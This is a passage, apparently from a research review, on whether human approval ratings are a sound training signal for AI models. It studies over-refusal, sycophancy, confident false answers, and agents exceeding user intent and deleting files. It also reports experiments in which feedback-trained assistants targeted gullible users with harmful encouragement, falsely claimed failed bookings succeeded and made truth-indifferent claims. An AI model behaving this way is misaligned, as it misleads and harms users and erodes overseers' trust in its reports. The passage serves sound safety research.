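A preference for plain statements may be harmful because readers treat them as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to difficult trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They said they would rely on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic or plain, but look it up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt. An assistant that learns to leave out "I'm not sure" therefore sounds about as certain to readers as one that says it is sure.

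### After a confident answer turns out to be wrong

Zhou and colleagues also tested what people do when they find out that a confident answer was wrong. Participants, in three groups of 25, played 50 rounds of a game in which an imaginary assistant named Marvin answered questions about capital cities. They could rely on Marvin, gaining a point if he was right and losing one if he was wrong, or look up the answer later for no points. They received feedback after each round.

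In the first group, Marvin always sounded sure when he was right and unsure when he was wrong. Participants learned to use this, and after about 20 rounds they relied on 99% of his confident answers and 1% of his unsure ones.

In the second group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants became somewhat more wary but still relied on 81% of his confident answers in those rounds, compared with 94% in the early rounds of the first group.

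Relying on the confident answers was a sensible way to play, though Zhou and colleagues call it overreliance. About 66% of the confident answers in those rounds were right, so relying on all of them earned an average of 0.32 points per answer, while looking them up earned nothing. Participants were unlikely to know the capitals, so they had little else to judge the answers by. Users may likewise keep trusting confident answers because these are often more likely to be right than doubtful ones.

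In the remaining 30 rounds, Marvin's wording was reliable again, but these participants made the right decision only 86% of the time, compared with 98% in the third group, where Marvin had at first sounded unsure about some correct answers. Both groups lost points while the wording was unreliable, but misplaced confidence also left people worse at using good information afterwards. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't paying attention, so the typical person might do worse.

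None of these participants said which answers they liked. The game shows that people keep relying on confident answers after some turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't show whether they would withdraw a positive rating.

Research on human advisers is more favourable to caution. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites Gaertig and Simmons (2018), who found that people did not inherently dislike advisers who expressed uncertainty, and Palmeira and Heath (2025), who found that an adviser can seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. But it also cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people trust and rely on a language model less.

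These results needn't conflict. An adviser who is sure of some answers and unsure of others appears to know which answers are reliable. But a single hedged answer could come from a well-calibrated assistant or from one that always hedges, and users who rate one answer, or raters who compare two, rarely see enough answers to tell which.

### Agreement with the user

The largest experiments on agreement concern personal conflicts, where there is often no fact to look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared the advice of 11 language models with human judgments. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or otherwise harming someone.

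The researchers then ran experiments with about 2,400 participants. Some imagined themselves in a conflict that the researchers described, and others talked to an assistant about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive answers that took their side or answers that did not.

When the assistant took people's side, they became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. Delivering the same content in a more neutral tone made no difference, so the effect seems to come from the endorsement rather than friendly phrasing.

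This experiment helps show how the same kind of user would have rated a less agreeable answer, which the thumbs ratings of Claude conversations could not. Because it assigned answers at random, differences in topic or personality can't explain why the agreeable ones scored higher. Approval and a possible harm also rose together.

How much harm an assistant does by taking a user's side depends on whether the user was at fault. A user who did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise, and supporting them is good advice. The evidence of risk is strongest where the assistant approved of behaviour that most people would consider wrong. The experiments also measured only what people said they intended to do, and someone who felt vindicated might still apologise the next day.

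Each participant judged only one kind of answer. If they had seen one assistant say they owed their sister an apology and another say they had done nothing wrong, they might have recognised the second answer as flattery. They might also have been relieved and chosen it.

### Refusals and partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of refusing a request. Each of the 480 American participants judged eight answers, for 3,840 judgments in all. The requests were neutral, and each came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For a question about how companies prevent network intrusions, the motive was either protecting an employer's network or breaking into someone else's.

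GPT-4o had written five responses to each request in advance:

- Full compliance gave a specific and complete answer.
- Partial compliance gave general information and left out useful details, without mentioning that it was leaving anything out.
- Redirection declined but offered help with a safer topic.
- An explained refusal gave a reason.
- A direct refusal gave none.

On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with full compliance averaged about 5.5. A direct refusal lowered it by 3.45 points and partial compliance by 1.41.

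Zheng and colleagues conclude that participants with a harmful motive reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a harmless one, but their own figures indicate the opposite. The assistant answered harmless requests and refused harmful ones for half the participants, and did the reverse for the other half. The motive and the response together therefore determine whether it behaved correctly. The regression behind the conclusion tries to estimate separate effects for motive, response and correct behaviour, as well as the interactions between motive and response, so it has no unique solution.

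The average it predicts for each combination of motive and response does not have this problem. Adding up the published coefficients gives the following gaps in satisfaction compared with full compliance:

| Response | Harmless motive | Harmful motive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.56 | −1.25 | −1.41 |
| Redirection | −3.01 | −2.47 | −2.74 |
| Explained refusal | −3.16 | −2.21 | −2.68 |
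| Direct refusal | −3.94 | −2.95 | −3.45 |

The last column averages the other two and matches the overall effects the paper reports. Participants with a harmful motive minded every kind of refusal less, by up to one point, perhaps because they felt the assistant had reason to refuse.

Participants still much preferred full compliance, but this doesn't show that they preferred a risky response. Zheng and colleagues had screened every answer to make sure it contained nothing harmful, and the requests included questions about how vaccines work and why a balanced diet is good for you. Explaining vaccines to someone who plans to campaign against them does little damage. The experiment mainly shows how much people dislike refusals of requests that look innocent. Participants were also playing a role, and the researchers could not confirm that they stayed in it.

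Partial compliance avoids more than half of the lost satisfaction, so the researchers recommend it. But users aren't told that something is being withheld, a drawback the satisfaction scale doesn't measure. Vague advice may only annoy someone trying to recover deleted messages, but someone asking about a drug interaction may think they have been told everything important. Rewarding satisfaction alone could teach an assistant to hide its refusals, when it would be safer to say openly which part it won't answer.

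### A false answer or no answer

An assistant may also decline to answer because it doesn't know. Nahar and colleagues tested whether people would rather have a false answer than none. In February 2026, 599 Americans each read 18 questions with AI-generated replies and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The questions came from a public test of common misconceptions, such as whether you should wash chicken before cooking it.

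Some replies were correct and some were false, which the researchers call hallucinations. In four of the five groups, either two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, which stated only that the system was unable to answer or added that it had found too little information or conflicting information. Average satisfaction in those four groups was:

| Refusals among the 18 replies | Correct answer | False answer | Refusal |
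|---|---|---|---|
| Two, without a reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, without a reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants in every group were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction by 0.68 points when refusals were rare. When they were more frequent, the rise was 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

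Nahar and colleagues emphasise that participants preferred false answers to refusals even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate. However, nobody told the participants which answers were false, and they rated the accuracy of false answers at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for correct ones. People can reasonably prefer an answer that seems moderately accurate to no answer, so the experiment doesn't show that they want answers they know to be false.

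The refusals were also unnecessary, since the questions had known answers and the researchers had made up the reasons for refusing. People might be more forgiving of an assistant that admits ignorance about something obscure.

Even so, average satisfaction would be a bad reward for training. A guess would score 3.75 if right and 2.98 if wrong, while a refusal without a reason would score 1.23. An assistant would therefore get a higher reward for guessing than for admitting ignorance, even if its guess were certain to be wrong.

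The developer could subtract points for wrong answers. To make refusal the better choice whenever the assistant is less than 50% sure, the penalty would have to be about 4.3 points, more than the whole range of the satisfaction scale. If refusals came with a reason and stayed rare, the penalty would still have to be 2.9 points. Rewarding approval also favours explanations that sound good, whether or not they give the real reasons.

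### From approval in an experiment to a training signal

The participants in these experiments are not the people whose feedback trains assistants. Most were American adults doing short paid tasks online, and the researchers chose the questions. A user who gives a thumbs-up usually needs the answer, so a refusal matters more to them than to a participant who doesn't care what the capital of Palau is. Paid raters are more like these participants, but they follow the developer's instructions.

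Instructions can make a large difference to ratings. Zheng and colleagues also asked participants how ethically appropriate each answer was. When the user's motive was harmful, the same calculation puts a direct refusal 1.66 points below full compliance on this scale, compared with 2.95 points on satisfaction. Participants still preferred full compliance, but asking about ethics nearly halved the gap. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters with precise instructions and incentives to be careful, which would help most with errors that raters can check.

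Ratings on a scale also don't translate directly into pairwise preferences. As in the earlier college grant example, an answer that a minority values highly can have the better average score and still lose most of its comparisons. The mixed-pair tilt therefore can't be calculated from the size of an effect on a satisfaction scale, and the effect could even reverse in pairwise comparisons.

Seeing two answers together may also change people's minds. A participant who reads only a false answer may find it convincing, but one who also sees another assistant reply "I don't know" or give a different answer has a reason to doubt it.

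Ratings also depend on whether people judge single answers or the assistant as a whole. At the end of the experiment, Nahar and colleagues asked participants how competent, trustworthy and useful the system was, and whether they would use it again. The system that never refused scored only 0.09 points higher on average than those that did (95% interval −0.10 to 0.28). People who strongly disliked the individual refusals did not rate the system lower because of them. The exception was people with a strong dislike of ambiguity, who rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher.

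In this experiment, rewarding each answer by its rating would have discouraged the assistant from refusing, but ratings of the whole session would have given a developer little reason to discourage refusals. In real use, refusals drove some groups of users away, so a developer who relied on session ratings might also see a drawback to refusing. But most people seem about as content after a session with up to four refusals in 18 replies as after one with none.

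The participants also rated the correct and false answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. An assistant that declines when unsure is more reliable when it does answer, but 18 replies were not enough for people to notice or reward this.

Reward models can rank responses differently from the people in experiments. Zheng and colleagues tested five public reward models, and GPT-4o acting as a judge, on the same kinds of response. Most of these evaluators favoured compliance on the neutral requests but switched to direct or explained refusals when a harmful motive was added. Partial compliance, which participants liked best among the alternatives to a full answer, often came last. On a second set of requests that sounded openly harmful, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while the others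 ranked it lower. Training with different reward models could therefore push assistants in opposite directions on the same request, even if their users want the same thing.

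## Experiments on whether raters notice the risk

Preference data don't show whether a rater who approved a risky response accepted the risk or failed to notice it. A programmer might accept the risk of letting an agent skip a backup to save ten minutes, or might approve a command without realising that it deletes the only backup.

Suppose a risky answer saves the rater effort worth 2 points but has a 10% chance of causing 50 points of harm. The expected harm is 5 points, so a rater who knows the chance and counts all the harm picks the safer answer. A rater who thinks the chance is only 1% expects 0.5 points of harm and picks the risky answer. A rater who knows the true chance but counts only a fifth of the harm, perhaps because most of it would fall on strangers, weighs it at 1 point and also picks the risky answer.

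An experimenter can test whether a rater missed a risk or accepted it by pointing out the risk and asking for the rating again. Better information would change the choice of a rater who missed the risk, but not of one who accepted it. If raters miss risks, a developer can show them more information, give them more time, hire experts, or wait to see the consequences before asking for ratings. When raters knowingly accept a risk, as they might when an assistant gives skilled help with something dangerous, the developer has to give harm more weight or set a rule that overrides approval. But if the harm falls only on the person who accepts it, the developer may have no good reason to interfere.

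### Ratings without a settled view

Some raters may have no real opinion about an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, sort ratings into four kinds:

- A non-attitude is a rating from someone who has no view and answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms on the spot from whatever aspect of the answer stands out.
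- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread task.
- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and when the wording changes.

In PRISM, where people scored answers from 0 to 100, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. The split between categories is less certain than the inconsistency itself, because the researchers classified cases partly by content, assuming that a greeting gives nobody grounds for a preference.

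Judgments of harm were also unstable. The PluriHarms dataset contains people's ratings of how harmful requests are. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons between requests with the same meaning but different wording, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls, but gave 0 to a more technically worded version. The rater probably missed the danger in the technical version, since the score of 100 shows that they did not find it acceptable.

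The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. This gap could partly be a ceiling effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But consistent raters can still be wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent ones would produce a better reward model.

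They also argue that time pressure encourages snap judgments and that requiring an answer leads people to state opinions they don't hold. Their evidence comes from older research, including surveys in which the answers changed markedly once people could choose "I don't know". They did not test either effect on people rating AI answers.

The effect of such ratings on training depends on how people choose when they have no view. Suppose attentive raters pick the safer response in 90% of mixed pairs. If 40% of raters instead choose at random, the safer response still wins 74% of the time. The mixed-pair tilt moves from −2.20 to −1.05, so random choices weaken the preference for safety but can't reverse it. Raters who go by a conspicuous quality, such as how complete an answer looks, can reverse it. If they make up 60% of the pool and choose the risky response 80% of the time because of that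 quality, it wins 52% of mixed pairs.

### Why raters disagree about what is unsafe

Raters who pay attention may still apply different standards. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to work out each rater's standard from the labels alone, because people often can't explain their own decisions accurately.

The method first lists the concepts present in each conversation, such as a mention of a weapon or a follow-up question from the assistant. It then finds combinations of concepts that predict when a particular rater will label a response unsafe. For example, a rule might flag a response if the user makes a false claim and the assistant changes the subject. In a test with two artificial raters, one was instructed to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. The method identified this difference from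 their labels.

The researchers applied the method to DICES-350, an earlier dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations. The users in these conversations tried to provoke the assistant, and raters had to say whether its response was safe. Because everyone judged the same material, differences in the conversations can't explain the disagreement. The researchers compared each person's rules with those that fitted safety experts' labels and found several reasons for disagreement:

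- Some people misread the task. They marked a response unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even if the assistant had responded safely.
- The policy was unclear. Some people thought that changing the subject was an inadequate reply to a harmful message, or that a follow-up question invited more of the same. The experts considered both acceptable.
- Groups differed in what they considered harmful. In one conversation, the assistant recommended tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe.

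When raters disagree, the remedy depends on the cause. Better training helps raters who misread the task, and clearer wording helps where the policy is ambiguous. If raters understand the policy but hold different values, the developer has to decide whose judgment should count. A majority vote doesn't show which of these problems caused the disagreement.

In the first two cases, raters saw danger where the experts saw none. Training on their labels might produce an assistant that refuses too often. However, the comparison looked for rules that a rater used and the experts did not, so it was suited to finding raters who were too strict. Finding harm that raters overlooked would require looking for rules that only the experts used.

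The rules may also be less stable than they look. The main accuracy tests used language models as raters, which tend to disagree with one another less than people do. The PRISM results suggest that some people would label the same conversation differently a week later, so a rule that fits one week's labels may partly fit random variation.

### What ChatGPT users say they notice

Users sometimes notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. Many users recognised stock praise, such as being told that an ordinary question was brilliant, and found it irritating.

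Users needed more effort to notice unjustified agreement. Some proposed business ideas they knew were bad, and ChatGPT supported the ideas. Others asked the same question from a different angle, pretended to be someone else, or compared the answer with a book or another assistant. These checks provide a second answer for comparison, which users usually lack when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. But users have to be suspicious already to try them. One user said they had been confident in a project because of ChatGPT's praise, then lost all motivation when they learned how readily it praised people.

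Noticing sycophancy did not always make people dislike it. Some users valued the reassurance during mental health crises, after trauma or when they were isolated. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings towards sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% expressed serious concern. Users who knew the assistant tended to agree and still welcomed it fit the description of accepted risk, although some may have been right that they needed support.

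The percentages come from counting words, so they are rough. The study also can't show how many people fail to notice sycophancy, because someone who believes the praise has no reason to complain about it. Many Reddit users can describe the problem, but most users could still be missing it in their own conversations.

### Ratings before and after the consequences

Even an attentive rater can't see consequences that haven't happened yet. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings improve when people learn how their decision turned out.

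Their explanation is that an immediate rating depends on the rater's prediction of the outcome, which the assistant can influence. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. An assistant falsely says that one does, and the customer is 90% sure this is true. If a suitable television would be worth 0.8 points to the customer and an unsuitable one −1, the purchase appears to be worth 0.62 points. An honest assistant would lead the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0. The false answer therefore seems better to the customer until the television arrives.

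Customers give a hindsight rating after they know the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad ones may be unethical, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating outcomes with a language model. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the assistant can't gain by raising the customer's hopes, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant said to the customer.

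The researchers trained small open models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the adviser could see the features of three products but the customer could not. A larger language model played both the customer and the rater, choosing the better of two interactions with the adviser. For each task, the researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training, either before or after the simulated customer learned the outcome.

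A score measured how well the customer did: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and, for a suitable one, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. With immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while their score fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. The adviser had learned to make false claims about the products. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and the score rose.

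The researchers also tested two of the trained advisers on 200 people, half using each one. Participants rated their adviser after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and were allowed to return it. Finally, all participants rated their adviser again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
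| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two advisers about equally, although one had served them much worse. After they learned it, their ratings of that adviser fell by more than a point, which is good evidence that they had missed the risk rather than accepted it. The first ratings also did not correlate significantly with the results of that adviser's advice.

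The training ratings came from a language model, so the experiment does not show that people's immediate ratings would have produced a dishonest adviser. The human raters only slightly favoured the dishonest adviser, so their ratings would have given a developer little reason to choose one adviser over the other and could not have corrected the problem.

Non-buyers also learned nothing new before giving their second rating, so a customer who wrongly believed that no product was suitable would not have discovered the mistake. This partial hindsight could make an adviser too discouraging. Liang and colleagues also trained an adviser with full information about the outcome, which should reduce that risk.

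A shopper can soon check whether the product meets the requirement. Hindsight helps raters less when a false belief persists or when the harm falls on someone they never meet.

### Approving code

Code can appear to work and still contain a security flaw. A login page may accept every correct password and reject every wrong one the developer tries, yet let in an attacker who types a fragment of database code. A developer who judges the page by ordinary use would approve it without noticing the flaw. The models described in the next section, which learn to convince raters of wrong answers, could make such errors harder to catch.

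*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so code that passes them can still contain vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites two further findings. Gao and colleagues found that developers merged code changes co-written with AI faster than human-only changes, with fewer recorded comments and reviews. The reviewers may have been careless, but the changes may also have been simpler. In an eye-tracking study, developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, which suggests they were wary of it, but they did not review it more thoroughly overall.

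These findings make it likely that reviewers miss flaws, but they don't show how often. Measuring that would require planting known security flaws in working code and counting how many reviewers notice them. None of the studies cited here reports such a test. To tell whether reviewers missed a risk or accepted it, the experimenter would also need to reveal the flaw and ask them to rate the code again. Some might still approve it, for example if they wanted a prototype that nobody else would use.

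### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when asked about a whole approach.

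A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users miss risks, because most commands are routine. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who rejected only the dangerous ones would still approve 99.9% of commands. A more useful measure is how often people approve dangerous commands.

To measure this, the company had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

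The decline suggests that people stopped reading the prompts closely. But the testers had none of their own files at stake, so some may have understood the command and not cared. The study didn't separate these explanations, though it would have helped to ask the testers afterwards what the command would have done. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the results to support making the automated check the default.

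In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who says "Clean up the PR" is asking Claude to tidy a proposed code change, not necessarily to overwrite the project's history.

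Plain descriptions give people a better chance of recognising a risk. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. The descriptions of these actions named the data, recipient or amount of money involved.

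One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a language model allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first set rules for whether to allow, block or be asked about four kinds of action. The table shows how often participants approved the seven extra actions when asked.

| Extra action | Decided every action | Model screened first | Set own rules |
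|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

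Participants who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones but only 40% of the extra ones, so they clearly distinguished between the two. They were most willing to allow the harmless phone call and least willing to announce their absence from home. Because the prompts stated the consequences, these approvals are closer to knowingly accepting risk than the testers' approvals of dangerous commands.

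However, going beyond a task isn't always harmful. A person may decide that travel insurance they hadn't asked for is a good idea. The day was also imaginary, so nobody lost money or privacy.

The third group's approval rates are harder to compare, because participants saw a prompt only when their own rule was "ask". But this group also blocked fewer extra actions overall, 40% compared with 60% in the first group. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the resulting requests. Some of the third group joined after random assignment had ended, so differences between participants may explain part of the gap.

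Despite these results, participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control. A developer relying on those ratings would not have learned that one design let through more unrequested actions.

Reports of real damage include both risks that users didn't see and risks they accepted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users knew the risk but had switched on a mode that approves every action because they didn't want to answer hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will do. A few reports fell into both groups.

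A clearer description of the effects would help the users who saw an uninformative prompt, but not those who had turned prompts off. Those users need fewer interruptions, an automated check or a way to undo the damage. They had accepted some risk in general, but might not have accepted the particular action that destroyed their files.

Users may also keep watching an agent whose actions they approve automatically. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be moving their attention from individual prompts to the work as a whole. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that people adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. The researchers advise designers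 not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

If a developer used approvals as a training reward, the reward would slightly discourage dangerous commands, because testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands and 97% of ordinary prompts, assuming the two figures are comparable. After 50 prompts, testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands, so the difference almost disappears.

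None of these studies had people rate a cautious agent and a bold one on the same task, so they give no mixed-pair tilt for agents. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (not the team that studied confident wording) in which 48 people preferred an agent that asked for confirmation during a task to one that asked only at the end. This suggests that people welcome some interruptions, but the experiment varied when the agents asked, not how much risk they took. A direct test would have to vary risk and interruptions separately, since people might mark down a cautious agent only because it kept asking questions.

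## Experiments that train models on approval

Several research groups have trained models on approval and compared their behaviour before and after. Most of these experiments use small open models from 2023 and 2024, and in some, another language model gives the ratings instead of a person.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an assistant repeatedly on thumbs ratings. No real users took part. Language models wrote the users' messages and rated the replies, in four settings:

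- In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking, and often hopes for permission to carry on.
- In the booking setting, a user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool returns an error that only the assistant can see.
- In the advice setting, a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- In the political setting, a user asks a question that reveals their own opinion.

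The simulated user scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They did this because the language models were very bad at giving only occasional thumbs ratings when asked to.

The researchers trained the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which defines an answer's reward, r, in the same way as DPO, by how much likelier the answer has become since training began. DPO compares this reward with that of a rejected answer to the same prompt. KTO compares it with a reference point, z, which is roughly the average reward of the model's own answers. Leaving aside the weights that balance good examples against bad ones, training tries to increase:

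sigmoid(r − z) for a thumbs-up answer

sigmoid(z − r) for a thumbs-down answer

This makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, relative to what the model usually writes. The sigmoid flattens at both ends, so once an answer is far from the reference point, pushing it further brings little gain. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people similarly judge gains and losses against a reference point.

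The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained for safety. It behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. After each round of training, the new model held fresh conversations and the simulated users rated them. Training continued until their satisfaction stopped rising. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering selling her pharmacy's medication to pay for tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. In the booking setting, the assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, carried on as if no error had occurred, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

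In theory, a model can't learn a harmful answer that it never samples. Here, the starting model rarely gave extreme answers, but slightly more agreeable replies earned slightly better ratings, and repeated rounds of training could make its replies more and more agreeable.

The results depend heavily on how the simulated users behaved. In the advice setting, users who did the harmful thing had a good experience and so gave higher ratings later, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. In the first therapy runs, every user rewarded encouragement. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. The booking setting is more convincing in this respect, because anyone who believes their flight is booked has reason to be satisfied.

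### Singling out the users who reward it

Many people with a gambling problem would rather hear the truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with some users who rewarded harmful encouragement and others who rewarded good advice. Notes in the assistant's memory described the first group as easily led and the second as independent. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating everyone else appropriately.

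The assistant also learned to treat users differently when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In another run, half the users rewarded encouragement, and the notes distinguished them from the rest only by whether they liked red or blue. The assistant learned to give harmful advice to users who liked red. When nothing in the opening material distinguished the groups, the assistant had to rely on how users responded during the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded them and in 20% of conversations with the others.

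A made-up example illustrates the reason. Suppose encouraging a bad plan raises the rating by three points with 2% of users and lowers it by three points with the rest. A model that treats all users alike would lower its average rating by 2.88 points by encouraging the plan, so training discourages it. But suppose 90% of the small group and 1% of everyone else mention that they trust the assistant completely. About 65% of the users who say this belong to the small group, so encouraging them raises their average rating. A developer watching the average rating across all users would hardly notice, because it would rise by less than 0.03 points.

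Labelling only extreme conversations can also magnify a small group's influence. If all the conversations with the 2% ranked in the top sixteenth, they would make up nearly a third of the thumbs-up examples.

A thumbs rating comes from the person in the conversation, so the assistant may have information about that person's weaknesses. Paid raters who compare finished answers are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about them.

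### What the safeguards did

Williams and colleagues first tried adding safety examples from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. These did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The model could apparently learn to behave well on ordinary safety prompts while learning to behave badly with simulated patients.

The extra examples improved the model's scores on public tests, which made the problem harder to find. Even without these examples, the harmful models often scored no worse than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. In the version where 2% of users rewarded harm, the difference disappeared.

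The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it flagged as harmful before training. The researchers also tried giving it a written set of principles, having it rate harm on a five-point scale, and training against the flagged conversations instead of discarding them. These filters often helped, but none worked best in every case.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking. The filter let through many of these replies because they looked innocent, such as asking whether the user really wants to visit New York in this weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

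Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers asked one of the trained models to reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues also found harmful behaviour after training Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The experiments are good evidence that thumbs ratings can teach targeted manipulation. But they used 2024 models trained almost entirely on one kind of feedback, so they don't show how often current assistants learn such manipulation when developers combine several rewards.

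### Claims that no longer follow the evidence

The booking assistant claimed success after seeing an error message. Training could have made it worse at telling what was true, or it could have made its statements depend less on what it could tell was true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Machine Bullshit*. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth to say something else.

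The team reused the shopping advisers that it had trained on a simulated customer's immediate ratings in its hindsight study. It then controlled what the advisers could see about the cheapest product and recorded how often the advisers claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted.

| Information available to the adviser | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
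|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases were equally common, the adviser would have had evidence for 73% of its positive claims before training and only 39% afterwards. A customer would therefore have learned much less from being told that the product was suitable.

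To check whether the model could still tell the difference, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability of its answer as its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

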